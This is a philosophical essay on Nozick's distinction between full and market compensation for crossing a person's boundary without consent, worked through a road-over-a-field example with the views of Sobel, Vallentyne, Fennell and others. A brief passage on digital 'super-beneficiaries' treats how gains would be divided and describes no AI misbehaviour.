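# Whether compensation for crossing a person's boundary must include a share of the gains

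## What does compensation restore, and what does it leave out?

Compensation is what one person gives another, usually in money, to make up for a loss. Courts order it for broken bones and flooded cellars, and governments pay it when they take land for a railway. Most disputes about compensation concern the size of the loss. But sometimes the person who caused the loss gained far more from it than the other person lost. He still has a profit after paying for the loss, and it is not obvious whether the other person has a claim to part of it.

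The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) discussed this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), his defence of a state that does little more than protect people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract. He distinguished two sums that might be due, which can differ widely. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. Market compensation is the price the two parties would have agreed on if they had negotiated first.

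### A road over a field

A builder wants to run a road over a field. He would pay up to $100,000 for permission, perhaps because the next-best route would cost him that much more. The owner would accept no less than $40,000.

Nozick pictures a line in moral space around each person, marking off what others may not do to that person without consent. This line is the person's boundary, and it encloses her body and any land or goods she owns. For John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher from whom Nozick starts, natural rights fix where the line runs. Other philosophers draw it on other grounds, but the question about payment arises wherever it runs. The builder crosses the owner's boundary if he sends his bulldozers onto her field without her permission, but not if she has agreed. Below, "the owner" means the person whose boundary it is, even when the thing crossed is her body, and "the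 taker" means whoever crosses it.

A person can cross someone's boundary without doing wrong. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* (Vallentyne 2011) distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. Someone infringes a right by crossing the boundary it protects without suitable authorization, and violates it only if he also lacks a conclusive justification. A man who drives across a woman's field to reach a burning house infringes her right but probably does not violate it. On Vallentyne's account, he will typically still owe her an apology or compensation for the ruts.

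The owner would rather keep her field whole than have the road and $39,000, but she would prefer the road if it came with $41,000. At $40,000 she does not care which she gets, so that is her minimum price. Economists would say that the whole field and the field with a road plus $40,000 lie on the same indifference curve, which is a set of situations that a person ranks as equally good. The $40,000 covers everything she minds about the road, including the noise and the loss of a view she grew up with, so it may be well above what the strip of land would fetch at auction.

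Nozick writes $n for the most the buyer would pay and $m for the least the seller would accept. If n is larger than m, there is a bargain that both would welcome. The surplus is n − m, here $60,000, and the price determines how it is divided. At a price p, the owner gains p − $40,000 and the builder gains $100,000 − p, which add up to $60,000 whatever p is.

| Price of permission | Owner's gain | Builder's gain |
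|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| $70,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

Moving from one row to another always helps one party at the other's expense. Economists call a range of agreements with this property the contract curve. Leaving the field alone is not on the curve, since both parties would prefer a road at $70,000 to no road. A road at $30,000 is not on it either, because the owner would refuse.

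### Full compensation

Now suppose the builder does not ask. He builds the road, and the owner demands payment.

On Nozick's definition, a payment compensates her for what he did if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been with no road and no payment. $40,000 is enough to do that.

Strictly, $70,000 also qualifies, since "at least as high" only sets a floor. Later in the chapter, Nozick narrows the idea by defining full compensation as an amount "sufficient, but barely so" to make the person say afterwards that she is glad the thing happened. (An owner who receives exactly her minimum price would be neither glad nor sorry, but the intention is clear enough.) On this definition, full compensation for the road is exactly $40,000.

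The comparison is between the owner's actual position and the one she would have been in without the crossing, not between her positions before and after it. Nozick admits that he passes over the general difficulties with such comparisons and some particular ones, such as whether an owner whose fortunes were already falling should be restored to her earlier position or only to the one she was heading for. The choice of baseline, the situation we compare the owner's position with, will matter a good deal later.

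He does discuss one difficulty, which is that the owner's response affects the size of her loss. Suppose the road cuts her field in two. If she spends $2,000 on a new gate and keeps farming the far side, her total loss is $40,000, including the gate. If she stops farming the far side, she saves the $2,000 but forgoes crops worth $15,000, and her total loss is $53,000. Must the builder then pay the full $53,000?

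Nozick tentatively holds that the builder owes only for how much worse off his act would have made an owner who took reasonable precautions and adjusted sensibly. The builder pays $40,000, and the owner bears the other $13,000. Lawyers call a similar idea mitigation. Nozick's formula can also favour the owner. If she finds an unusually clever arrangement and loses only $35,000, the builder still owes her $40,000, because the payment depends on what a prudent owner would have lost. Nozick also considers making the builder pay the full $53,000. The owner would then never be worse off for her own failure to cope, and the builder could protect himself by paying her to put in the gate.

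This rule requires more measurement than the definition did. The owner's ranking of the possible situations is enough to establish that she is no worse off, but raising her by a set amount from her actual position requires measuring that amount. Nozick notes that he is therefore assuming utility on an interval scale, where the gaps between points have a definite size, like those between degrees on a thermometer. Dollars measure these gaps tolerably well for a field and a gate, but it is less clear what would measure them for an injury.

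The $40,000 leaves the owner as well off as she would have been otherwise, and the builder is $60,000 ahead. He gets the road on the best terms he could have negotiated with her, at the bottom of the contract curve, without having to bargain. Nozick thought this unfair, for reasons covered in a separate section.

### Market compensation

Market compensation is the price that the builder and the owner would have agreed on if they had negotiated for permission beforehand. In the road case it lies somewhere between $40,000 and $100,000, depending on how the negotiation would have gone.

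Despite its name, market compensation is the price of this permission between these two people, and it may be far above the going rate for farmland or for strips of it.

Nozick says that market compensation, the amount the parties would have agreed on beforehand, will usually be more than full compensation. An owner who knows that the builder badly wants to cross her field has no reason to settle for the minimum she would accept. Suppose that minimum is $40,000 and crossing is worth $100,000 to the builder, but a neighbour would let him cross an equally suitable field for $41,000. He would then pay her at most $41,000, so market compensation would be at most $1,000 more than full compensation. The difference is large only when the taker gains a great deal from crossing this particular boundary and has no good alternative.

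The two measures also differ in timing, though the road example doesn't show it. Nozick ties full compensation to how the person feels afterwards, and market compensation to what she would have agreed to beforehand. He imagines someone who hears of a neighbour's broken arm and $2,000 settlement and thinks the neighbour lucky. If a stranger then offered to break this person's arm at some point in the next month on the same terms, he would spend the month jumping at noises. Nozick remarks that fear looks different in hindsight, which makes it almost impossible to work out what someone would have charged in advance. The field case involves little dread, so $40,000 can represent the owner's view both before and after.

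Market compensation is harder to calculate than full compensation. To set full compensation, a court needs to know the owner's minimum price, which she has every reason to exaggerate. To set market compensation, it also needs to know the builder's maximum price, which he has every reason to understate, and it must guess what price the two would have negotiated. Nozick recommends that they actually negotiate. He thinks any other method would be highly inaccurate and incredibly cumbersome.

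Neither sum gives back the owner's power to refuse. If the builder had asked, she could have held out for $95,000, or changed her mind and kept her field. Legal theorists capture this difference by distinguishing property rules from liability rules, following a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that under a property rule, others must leave the choice to the owner, even when they would compensate her for losing it, while under a liability rule, they may decide for her as long as they pay for what she loses.

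The encyclopedia entry describes payment under a liability rule as making good a loss of utility or welfare, which would be $40,000 for the road. But a liability rule doesn't have to use that figure. A legislature could let the builder cross without asking and then charge him what he would have paid in a bargain. The owner would then receive some or all of the surplus without having a veto.

### Why Nozick asks

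The first part of Nozick's book answers the individualist anarchist, who holds that any state, however small, violates people's rights. Nozick imagines a territory without a government in which most people have hired the same agency to protect them. A few hold out and rely on their own judgement to punish those who wrong them, using methods that may well harm innocent people. Whether the agency may stop them depends on when one may forbid an act that crosses a boundary, or risks crossing one, and when one must allow it and collect compensation afterwards. So in his fourth chapter Nozick asks why any crossing should be forbidden if the person responsible compensates the victim, and why any should be allowed without the victim's prior consent.

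Nozick uses "forbidding" an act to mean attaching a penalty to it in addition to the compensation. If the law only makes the builder pay the owner $40,000, the crossing has a price, which he will gladly pay because the road is worth $100,000 to him. If the law adds a fine of $70,000, he loses money by crossing and would have done better to ask.

Nozick permits some crossings without consent, provided that the taker pays compensation, and forbids others. His readers disagree about how well this fits with the rest of the book. Vallentyne reads him as holding that rights are absolute, or very nearly so, with a possible exception for cases of "catastrophic moral horror", and concludes that for Nozick nobody ever permissibly infringes a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds a much weaker conception in the fourth chapter, on which a right by itself gives its holder only the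 protection of a liability rule. The encyclopedia's reading fits that chapter better, because Nozick does speak there of crossings that a person may permissibly commit if he pays afterwards. But Nozick also writes in the same chapter that such a system uses persons as means, and by the seventh chapter, as the encyclopedia entry points out, he again treats ownership as a right to decide. The text supports both readings, though it is hard to see how a single theory could be consistent with both.

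The two accounts are closer on the size of the payment. Vallentyne states Nozick's principle of rectification, the rule for putting past wrongs right, as a duty to compensate the victim for her loss of wellbeing. The encyclopedia says that the victim has a claim not to end up with less welfare on balance. Under either formula, the owner of the field gets $40,000 and the builder keeps his $60,000. Neither formula allows for market compensation, although Nozick introduced that idea in the same chapter and objected there to settlements that give one side the whole benefit of an exchange. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the standard summaries that "restoration only" was Nozick's considered view.

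Even a small loss can produce a surplus of any size, and the larger the surplus, the more this matters. Vallentyne imagines that a single hair from one person's head could make an antidote to a disease that is about to kill a thousand people. He uses the case to cast doubt on the idea that we own our bodies absolutely, but it also shows how far the surplus can exceed the loss. Full compensation for a hair is a few pennies at most, while the thousand people would pay everything they have for it if they had to. Few would want the hair's owner to collect that much, but it is less clear that pennies are therefore the right payment, for hairs or for fields.

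The taker may owe only restoration, which for the road means $40,000, or restoration plus a share of the surplus, which means a larger sum, up to $100,000. The difference would be very large if humans had to make way for the digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call super-beneficiaries. These are conscious machines that would draw far more well-being from the same resources than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom also expect the world in which they exist to be many orders of magnitude wealthier than today's.

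## Why did Nozick think full compensation is unfair?

A builder who pays the owner $40,000 for a road worth $100,000 to him has left her no worse off, but Nozick still objects. He makes this objection in barely three pages of his fourth chapter, under the heading "Dividing the Benefits of Exchange". He is answering the view that anyone may cross any boundary as long as they pay full compensation. One of his other arguments against this view is that people would fear some crossings, such as assaults, even if they knew they would be fully compensated. But he treats the two arguments as separate, and writes that the one about dividing the benefits would remain even if the one about fear failed.

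### The argument in steps

Nozick does not number his premises. Put in order, they are roughly these:

1. Full compensation leaves the owner exactly as well off as if nobody had crossed her boundary.
2. If the law lets anyone cross on those terms, nobody has a reason to pay an owner more than her minimum price. The law then has the same result as one requiring every bargain over permission to settle at the point on the contract curve that is best for the buyer.
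3. Any price between the owner's minimum and the buyer's maximum would benefit both, and no acceptable theory tells us which of these prices is the just one.
4. Nobody has given a reason why every exchange should settle at the point that one party likes best.
5. A rule that gives one party the whole benefit of every exchange, without a reason, divides the benefits unfairly and arbitrarily.
6. So a law that permits every crossing on full compensation divides the benefits unfairly and arbitrarily.

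The fifth premise is my wording of something Nozick leaves unstated, and it is the one most open to attack.

The second premise covers people who ask permission as well as people who don't, because a law about crossing without permission also affects bargaining. Suppose the builder asks the owner for permission and she wants $70,000. He can decline and bulldoze anyway, paying her $40,000 in compensation. Since her refusal can't stop him, he has no reason to offer her more than her minimum. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, compares this to requiring milk sellers to truthfully announce the lowest price they would accept.

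In practice, legal costs could raise the price of permission a little. If a dispute over compensation would cost the builder $3,000 in legal fees, he would pay up to $43,000 for permission rather than face the dispute. Nozick assumes that compensation is easy to collect, and on that assumption the price falls to $40,000.

### Seizing, and seizing again

Nozick then asks how such a law would distribute goods in general. Anyone could come to own a thing by seizing it and compensating whoever had it before. Someone else could then seize it from the new owner on the same terms.

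Suppose a violin's owner would sell it for no less than $4,000. A collector who values it at $9,000 takes it and leaves her $4,000. A week later, a violinist who values it at $15,000 takes it from the collector and must pay him his minimum price of $9,000. The violin has ended up with the person who values it most, and the surplus is $11,000. The violinist has $6,000 of that, the collector has $5,000 and the original owner has nothing. If the violinist had taken it from the owner first, she would have had all $11,000.

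Nozick asks, "Why should this sort of middleman receive anything?" A dealer in an ordinary market may earn his margin by finding a buyer or by bearing the risk that there isn't one, but the collector only got there before the violinist.

The example assumes that the original owner's minimum price stays at $4,000 whatever she knows. But if she knows about the violinist, she is unlikely to accept $4,000 from the collector when she could sell the violin for nearly $15,000. Her minimum price is then higher, and a collector who takes the violin and leaves her $4,000 makes her worse off. Nozick suggests that where a market exists, the least a seller will accept may be the market price. If so, full compensation would already include some of what other people would pay, and would look less unfair.

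There would probably be no market, though. The violinist will pay $15,000 only if she needs the owner's permission, and under this law she doesn't. So the owner's minimum price depends on whether the law protects the owner's power to refuse, which is the question in dispute. Nozick allowed that someone might separate what an owner wants from what she knows about other people's offers, but he thought nobody had done so.

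Nozick finds a similar problem in the way economists explain exchange. They usually say that two people trade because each prefers the other's good to his own. Yet a baseball team may trade a player for one it likes less, because it knows another team will then give it a player it likes more. The natural fix is to say that the team ranks a player at least as high as anyone it can get by trading him. But then nobody about to trade prefers the other person's good to his own, since he can turn his own into it, and the original explanation fails. Full compensation has the same problem, because it also relies on a ranking that is supposed to exist before any trading starts.

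In a footnote, Nozick rejects a distinction between the builder, who uses the field as a resource, and a factory whose soot drifts onto the field and damages it only as a side effect. Under this distinction, the builder should pay a market price, but the factory should pay just for the damage. Nozick argues that places to dump things are also resources that people can buy and sell, so the factory is using the field as a soot dump, which it could have rented.

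He doesn't obviously stick to this. When he discusses airport noise later in the chapter, he says those who benefit from the flights should compensate the homeowners for their losses. He does not say there that the homeowners should also share in the benefits, although by the reasoning of his footnote the airline is using their homes as a place to dump noise.

### Why a larger payment afterwards does not settle it

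Nozick says that a system cannot avoid the charge of unfairness by making the builder pay market compensation, since only an actual negotiation reliably reveals the price. This reason is puzzling because an inaccurate estimate is a practical fault, and a court that got the price roughly right would seem to have removed most of the unfairness.

Nozick can be read in two ways. On the first, the builder and the owner would have agreed on a definite price, but the court has trouble determining it. The unfairness then shrinks as the court's information improves. Even a poor estimate, say $55,000 when the true figure was $65,000, is fairer to the owner than $40,000.

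Or perhaps there is no fact about what price the two would have agreed on. Whether they settled at $55,000 or $65,000 might have depended on which of them was more patient that day, or on whether the builder let slip that he had already ordered the asphalt. A court that names a figure is then choosing how to divide the surplus, and by Nozick's third premise it has no theory of fair price to guide it. This strengthens his objection, but I doubt it strengthens it enough, because an arbitrary figure somewhere in the middle of the range is still less one-sided than always choosing the same end.

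Nozick seems to agree that a larger payment is at least an improvement. He imagines someone who announces that he may do something frightening to people and will compensate everyone, including those he only frightens. Nozick suggests that one might require this person to pay market compensation rather than just full compensation, which fits what he says about fair prices.

But paying the owner more is not the same as getting the owner's permission. Nozick considers a policy that would let people cross without asking whenever nobody fears that kind of crossing and negotiating beforehand would cost even slightly more than arranging compensation afterwards. Suppose lawyers would charge $5,000 to negotiate the road in advance and $4,900 to settle the owner's claim later. The policy would let the builder skip the negotiation to save $100.

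Nozick rejects this, and adds that it would make no difference if the builder paid more than full compensation so that the owner shared in the benefits. He thinks a system that permits such crossings still uses people as means, and that people have to live knowing that others may upset their plans at any time. He grants that we may want to allow some crossings because their benefits are very great, but he says that requiring the benefits to be "great enough" is little help when there is no social mechanism for deciding when they are.

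If the law forbids the crossing and the builder crosses anyway, Nozick expects him to lose his profit as well. He raises this when asking whether punishment would deter people who gain much more than their victims lose. On his account, a retributive theory sets the punishment by multiplying the harm by the wrongdoer's degree of responsibility for it. Suppose the harm is $40,000 and the builder is fully responsible. He pays $40,000 in compensation and $40,000 as punishment, and is still $20,000 ahead.

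Nozick replies that under a retributive theory, a wrongdoer also loses any ill-gotten gains left after he compensates his victims, separately from his punishment. The builder then loses his remaining $60,000 and ends up $40,000 worse off than if he had never built the road.

Even if the builder should not keep the $60,000 surplus, it does not follow that the owner should get any of it. Nozick says only that the gains should be removed or counterbalanced. In a footnote about money left over from penalties, he presumes that a protective agency would use it to lower its fees.

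| What the law does | Owner's gain | Builder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Permits the crossing for full compensation | $0 | $60,000 |
| Permits the crossing for a payment of $70,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Forbids the crossing, compensates the owner and removes the builder's profit | $0 | $0, before punishment |

### Unfair by what standard?

Nozick's third premise is open to an objection. He says that we lack any acceptable theory of a just price, and he cites the various attempts to build arbitration models for two-person bargaining as evidence. But if nobody knows which price is fair, it is unclear how he knows that the lowest one is unfair.

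I think Nozick can answer this. His complaint is about a rule, and we can often tell that a rule is unfair without knowing the right answer in any single case. Suppose a village arbitrator who settles disputes over hedges has ruled for the neighbour on the north side every time for thirty years. We may have no theory of who should win these disputes, and some of the northern neighbours were presumably in the right. We would still call his practice unfair if he couldn't explain why being on the north side matters.

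In the same way, an owner might sell for $40,000 because she is tired of haggling or fond of the builder, and Nozick would not object. But the rule he is attacking gives every owner only her minimum, whatever she is like and however much the other side wants what she has.

The opposite rule would require anyone who crosses a boundary to pay everything the crossing is worth to him. The builder would pay $100,000 and the owner would get the whole surplus. If our ignorance about fair prices were a defence of the first rule, it would be an equally good defence of this one. Anyone who prefers the first rule therefore needs a reason to favour takers over owners.

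This answer shows only that the rule needs a justification, not that it could never have one. Nozick says that nobody has produced a reason for always choosing one party's favourite point, but he was describing the debate as it stood in 1974. At least three reasons seem worth considering.

Convenience is the easiest argument for full compensation to dismiss, because it gives no reason to choose one end of the price range over the other. A court that awards full compensation needs to know only the owner's minimum price, but a court that awarded the builder's maximum would also need only one figure.

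Another possible reason is that takers and owners are the same people. If everyone crosses other people's boundaries about as often as others cross theirs, a rule that favours takers gives nobody an advantage in the long run. Nozick discusses a similar scheme for risk, Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death. Nozick thinks this would be unfair to some, such as children who die from these risks before they have had any comparable benefit. Sobel cites Peter Railton's further objection that people impose quite unequal risks on one another. Other crossings are unequal too. A construction company will build on far more fields than a smallholder will, so the gains would not even out.

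The most serious reason for thinking full compensation is fair is that an owner who is no worse off has nothing to complain about. Sobel examines this idea at some length.

### Sobel's larger payment

Sobel discusses libertarians who believe that people own themselves and therefore have very strong rights against any interference with their bodies. He imagines a pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If each itch infringes a strong right, most of the world's industry has to stop.

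Sobel finds a solution in Nozick, which he calls "cross and compensate". Others may cross a person's boundary without her consent if they pay her full compensation, as judged by her. Sobel offers two possible rationales for this. One is that forbidding all such crossings would leave people with too little freedom. The other, which he labels "No Harm, No Foul", is that a person has no complaint about a change if she likes the new situation at least as much as the old one.

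Nozick accepts cross and compensate only within limits. Sobel argues that Nozick's reasons for the limits are poor, and that Nozick should have either accepted the principle without restriction or given it up. Sobel calls the complaint about dividing the benefits "reasonable but also easily cured", since we can add a fair method of dividing them and have the taker pay somewhat more. He thinks the complaint does not help to restore the sanctity of people's boundaries.

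I think Sobel is right about the last point. An argument that $40,000 is too little supports a larger payment but doesn't by itself support a veto. If the builder had to pay $70,000, the fifth premise would no longer apply to him.

It is less clear that the remedy is easy, because it requires a fair way to divide the gains. Nozick said nobody had one, and Sobel does not supply one. Sobel does have a good reply to the complaint that the right sum is hard to find. Nozick relies on compensation for pollution, where the same difficulty arises, so he can't reasonably treat it as fatal here.

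Sobel's view that the complaint is reasonable also creates a problem for anyone who uses No Harm, No Foul to defend cross and compensate. At $40,000 the owner is exactly as well off as she would have been without the road. If she can still reasonably complain that the builder kept the whole benefit, then people can have a complaint even when they are no worse off. A defender of cross and compensate therefore can't both accept the larger payment and keep No Harm, No Foul in its simple form. Accepting the larger payment also removes the best reason for setting the price at the owner's minimum.

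Sobel rejects cross and compensate for reasons that have little to do with the surplus. He imagines someone like Howard Hughes, who is very rich and so anxious about contaminants that he will accept no payment, or only an extravagant one, for the slightest pollution of his air. Since polluters must leave him no worse off by his own judgment, he can shut them all down. Promising him a share of the surplus wouldn't help, because his minimum price is more than the polluters would pay, so there is no surplus to share.

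In another of Sobel's cases, an owner forbids a crossing for any payment, but some sum would in fact leave her content afterwards. Unlimited cross and compensate lets the builder go ahead against her explicit will. Sobel expects libertarians to object, since others could override her refusal whenever they can foresee that she won't mind in the end.

### Whether any sum would do

The case of the owner who refuses every offer suggests another explanation, that Nozick may have objected to the lack of consent. If so, no payment could put that right, wherever it falls between the two parties' limits, and Sobel's larger payment would not answer Nozick's objection.

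Several passages in Nozick's text support this reading. He does not allow crossings for marginal benefits, even when the payment exceeds full compensation. In the next chapter, he discusses the principle that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe something to it, and he says that even a flawless version would not remove the need for their consent. Later in the book, he holds that ownership is a right to decide. If so, a builder who pays the owner after finishing the road has still made her decision for her.

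Sobel replies to the charge that cross and compensate uses people as means. If being used makes someone worse off, the compensation can cover that loss. Sobel adds that Nozick's most passionate objections to using people are about sacrificing one person for the sake of others. Someone who thinks consent is the real issue can answer that making a person worse off for others' benefit is only one way of using her. Another is to go ahead without asking her, which need not make her worse off.

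On this reading, Nozick was already aware of two problems that Sobel raises against him. Sobel says that cross and compensate seems to make other people part-owners of our bodies, and that it lets them interrupt our plans too freely. But when Nozick lists his reasons against such a system, he mentions thwarted plans and the use of persons as means in the same sentence. He may have limited the principle because he foresaw these problems.

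A related criticism concerns how the protective agency compensates outsiders when it stops them from enforcing their own rights against its clients. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensation cannot remedy this infringement of the outsiders' rights if they have not consented. Varden argues that the compensation is either unnecessary on Nozick's own account of those rights or plays a role inconsistent with his commitment to voluntary agreement.

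This criticism also shows that the consent reading is incomplete. If missing consent were always a decisive fault, Nozick could not allow any crossing without it, and he does allow some. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) says the crucial point in Nozick's argument is the claim that compensation can sometimes mean no rights violation took place, rather than only redress one. Warren thinks the defence of the state fails, and he notes that many anarchists doubt whether there are facts about how much "worse off" an interaction makes someone. But it seems right to me that Nozick needs the claim, because the agency does not wait for the outsiders to agree.

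Vallentyne's definition of infringing a right is compatible with both views, because he gives two examples of what might authorize a crossing. One is the right-holder's permission, and the other is that the act does not set back her interests. If only permission counts, the builder infringes the owner's right however much he pays. If it is enough that the act does not set back the owner's interests, then whether the builder infringes the right depends on how much he pays.

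Sobel thinks that Nozick wavers between these views when he lets the cost of negotiating affect what people may do. If crossing with payment but without consent infringes a right, the expense of negotiating does not excuse it, short of a catastrophe. If it does not infringe a right, it is hard to see why it should be wrong just because negotiating is cheap. Sobel regards Nozick's appeal to negotiating costs as a lapse into weighing costs and benefits.

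The argument about dividing the benefits suggests a more charitable explanation. When negotiation is cheap, a builder who skips it avoids a price he could easily have found out, and he stands to keep the surplus. When negotiation would be prohibitively expensive, he has a better excuse for not asking. This explains why skipping a cheap negotiation is unfair to the owner, but not why it would infringe her right, so part of Sobel's objection stands.

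So the claim that consent matters and the amount does not fits what Nozick says about permission better than what he says about payment. He lists the division of benefits, along with fear and transaction costs, as one of three considerations for deciding which crossings to allow, and he would hardly have done so if he thought the price made no difference. He makes an exception for what he calls unproductive exchange, where the buyer only gets relief from something the seller would otherwise impose, and there he accepts full compensation as enough. In the case of the road, the builder could have asked and did not, and on Nozick's view no payment makes that permissible. The builder still owes the owner something, and the argument from dividing the benefits gives her a reason to ask for more than $40,000.

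## Is the lost chance to bargain itself a loss?

The owner may be owed more than $40,000 even without an argument about fairness. Full compensation has to leave her as well off as if the builder had not crossed her boundary, and a builder who would pay up to $100,000 for a road would usually try to buy permission if he had to. If he would have bought it, the owner has lost a sale as well as a strip of field, and full compensation has to cover the lost sale too. The comparison so far has been with an untouched field and no money, which leaves out the sale.

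### What would the builder have done instead?

Nozick's wording allows the lost chance to bargain to count as a loss. He compares the position of a person whose boundary was crossed with one in which she receives no compensation. In that second position, she might still have received a price for permitting the crossing.

The sum then depends on what the builder would have done. If we count the owner's position as zero when she has her whole field and no payment, a road that costs her $40,000 and a payment of c dollars put her at c − $40,000.

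If the builder would have walked away, she would have stayed at zero, so c must be $40,000. If he would have bought permission for $70,000, she would have been $30,000 ahead after her $40,000 loss, so c must be $70,000. If there was an even chance of a deal at that price, she would have been $15,000 ahead on average, so c must be $55,000.

| If the builder had not crossed | Where the owner would have been | Full compensation |
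|---|---|---|
| He would have walked away | $0 | $40,000 |
| He would have paid $70,000 for permission | $30,000 ahead | $70,000 |
| Either was equally likely | $15,000 ahead on average | $55,000 |

In general she gets $40,000 plus $30,000 times the probability of a deal. Awarding her half of $70,000 for the even chance would be a mistake, because she would still have had her field if the deal had failed.

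The figure of $55,000 assumes that the owner cares only about the average outcome. A cautious owner might accept a certain $12,000 in place of an even chance of $30,000, and then $52,000 would be enough. It also matters why the chance is even. If the builder had already made up his mind and the court can't find out which way, the right award is either $40,000 or $70,000. The court then misses it by $15,000 every time, though its errors even out over many cases. If the builder really was undecided, the owner lost only a chance.

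This measure has an odd result. A stubborn builder who would never have paid a farmer for permission owes $40,000, while a reasonable one who would have paid owes $70,000, although they did the same thing to the same field. Every builder therefore has a reason to claim that he would never have paid. A court could test that claim by looking at his alternatives. If the next-best route would have cost him $100,000 more, it is hard to believe he would have refused to pay $70,000 for this one. A large surplus makes a deal more likely, although it also gives the builder and the farmer more to fight over.

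Nozick probably did not mean to count the lost chance to bargain as a loss. He writes that market compensation will usually be more than full compensation, but if that chance counts, the two are equal whenever the parties would have reached a deal. His claim that full compensation gives the buyer the whole benefit also assumes that the owner would otherwise have had an untouched field.

Whether the lost chance to bargain is a loss depends on how we describe the builder's act. If the act is building a road, then without it there would be no road and nothing to sell. If the act is building a road without permission, then without it the builder might have built the road with permission. Nozick does not choose between these descriptions, but his conclusions depend on the first.

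### Other buyers, and a driver who may not drive

Nozick does allow the hope of a sale to affect the compensation in another way, by raising the owner's minimum price. For example, the violin's owner would want more than $4,000 once she knew about the violinist.

Suppose a pipeline company has offered the owner $65,000 for the same strip, and a pipeline would bother her as much as a road. If the builder takes the strip and the pipeline company goes elsewhere, compensation of less than $65,000 leaves her worse off. This is true even if the builder would not have bought the strip, because she lost the pipeline company's offer when he took it.

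Later in the chapter, Nozick seems to take the opposite view. He says that others may forbid people who are unusually dangerous when they do ordinary things, such as an epileptic who wants to drive, from doing them, but must compensate them for the disadvantage. Suppose taxis would cost the epileptic $3,000 a year, and his neighbours would pay him $10,000 a year to stay off the road if he were free to drive. Nozick says that he need receive only full compensation, and that the $10,000 he could have negotiated "is not part of his loss due to the prohibition". Nozick's reason concerns unproductive exchange, but the remark also raises the question of what counts as a loss.

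The two passages may be inconsistent. If knowledge of demand raises the owner's minimum price, it should raise the driver's too. He may know how frightened his neighbours are, and he would then want more than $3,000 for his car keys. So we can't reconcile the passages by saying that her minimum price depends on what she knows while his $10,000 is merely hypothetical.

Another suggestion is that compensation covers lost sales to other people but not a lost sale to the taker. The neighbours who would have paid the driver are the same people who forbid him to drive, but the pipeline company that would have paid the owner is not the builder. This reading would make the passages consistent. It would also mean that an owner who could have sold only to the builder would get $40,000. But Nozick applies his rule about the driver only to a "subclass of cases", which he contrasts with exchanges that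 benefit both sides, so it would be surprising if he meant it to cover fields.

The better explanation is that the driver could have sold his agreement not to drive only if he had been free to drive, and others are entitled to forbid that. Likewise, the owner could have sold permission only if she had been free to refuse it. The passages are consistent if losing the chance to bargain is a loss only for someone who was entitled to insist on a bargain.

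This isn't a perfect fit, because Nozick thinks others may forbid the driver to drive only if they compensate him. They owe him compensation, but he can't set the amount. An owner is in the same position under a law that lets anyone cross the owner's boundary if they pay full compensation.

### Is the argument circular?

The owner says that she has lost $30,000 because the builder would have paid $70,000 for permission, but in counting this as a loss she assumes that a law permitting crossings on full compensation is wrong, which is what she hoped to show. As with the violin, the builder would have paid that much only if she could have refused, and under that law she couldn't. If the law is right, she had no power of refusal to sell, so she can't have lost the price of it.

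The charge looks even more serious with numbers. Suppose the law lets anyone cross the field for $55,000 and there are no legal costs. Permission will then also cost $55,000, because neither side would accept worse terms than the law already provides. A court that asks what the owner would have received in a sale will therefore conclude that the award is exactly right.

The same would happen at $40,000, at $90,000, or even at $10,000. The owner would sell permission for $10,000, because if she refused, the bulldozers would come and she would get $10,000 anyway. If the law awarded nothing, permission would be free and the court would find that she had lost nothing. Any award up to $100,000 would therefore match the price she could have bargained for. If the award were higher than that, the builder would stop threatening to cross and would have to bargain.

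A court therefore can't assess a rule of compensation by asking what the owner would have got in a sale under that rule. But this doesn't show that $40,000 is the neutral figure, since an award of $10,000 passes the same test. Anyone who defends $40,000 has to compare the owner's position with one in which her field is untouched, whatever the law would have let the builder do, and the reason for choosing that comparison is presumably that she owns the field.

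A shopkeeper on the old road might also lose $40,000 when his customers start using the new one. The builder owes him nothing, because the shopkeeper had no right to their business. Nozick makes the general point in a footnote, saying that an act that lowers other people's utility raises the question of prohibition only if it also crosses the boundary of their rights.

Both the $40,000 and the $70,000 figures depend on a view about what the owner was entitled to, which the word "loss" doesn't settle. Someone who awards her $40,000 treats her as entitled to enjoy her field but not to control who uses it, while someone who awards her $70,000 treats her as entitled to both.

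The circularity objection shows that the lost sale can't be used to prove that the owner had a right to refuse. But the objection has no force if she had that right on other grounds. If the law forbids the crossing and the builder crosses anyway, the lost sale is an ordinary loss, like trampled wheat. If the law permits the crossing, her complaint must be against the law itself, and she needs an argument like Nozick's about dividing the benefits.

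### What fair market value leaves out

Legal scholars have discussed the lost chance to bargain mostly in connection with eminent domain, the American term for a government's power to take private land without the owner's consent. The constitutional measure of payment is fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For the strip of field, that might be $25,000, well below both the owner's minimum price and Nozick's market compensation.

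In *Taking Eminent Domain Apart* (2004), the legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell called the part of an owner's loss that fair market value does not cover the "uncompensated increment". She divided it into three components: the amount by which the owner values the property above its market value, the chance of selling it for more than the owner's own valuation, and the autonomy to choose when to sell.

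In the road example, the owner's valuation exceeds market value by $15,000. The chance of selling for more is worth another $15,000 if a deal at $70,000 had an even chance of succeeding. Autonomy has no obvious price. Of these three losses, Nozick's full compensation of $40,000 makes up only for the first, so the owner has still lost something on Fennell's list.

Brian Angelo Lee (2013), in *Just Undercompensation*, replies that fair market value covers more than this list suggests. He imagines a suburb of twenty identical houses. Each owner will sell only if the price covers the cost of moving and everything she would miss about her home, including her memories of it. The going price therefore reflects a typical amount of attachment, and a government that pays it leaves out only attachment beyond that amount. Lee also argues that sellers typically capture some of the surplus, so the price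 reflects a typical gain from trade.

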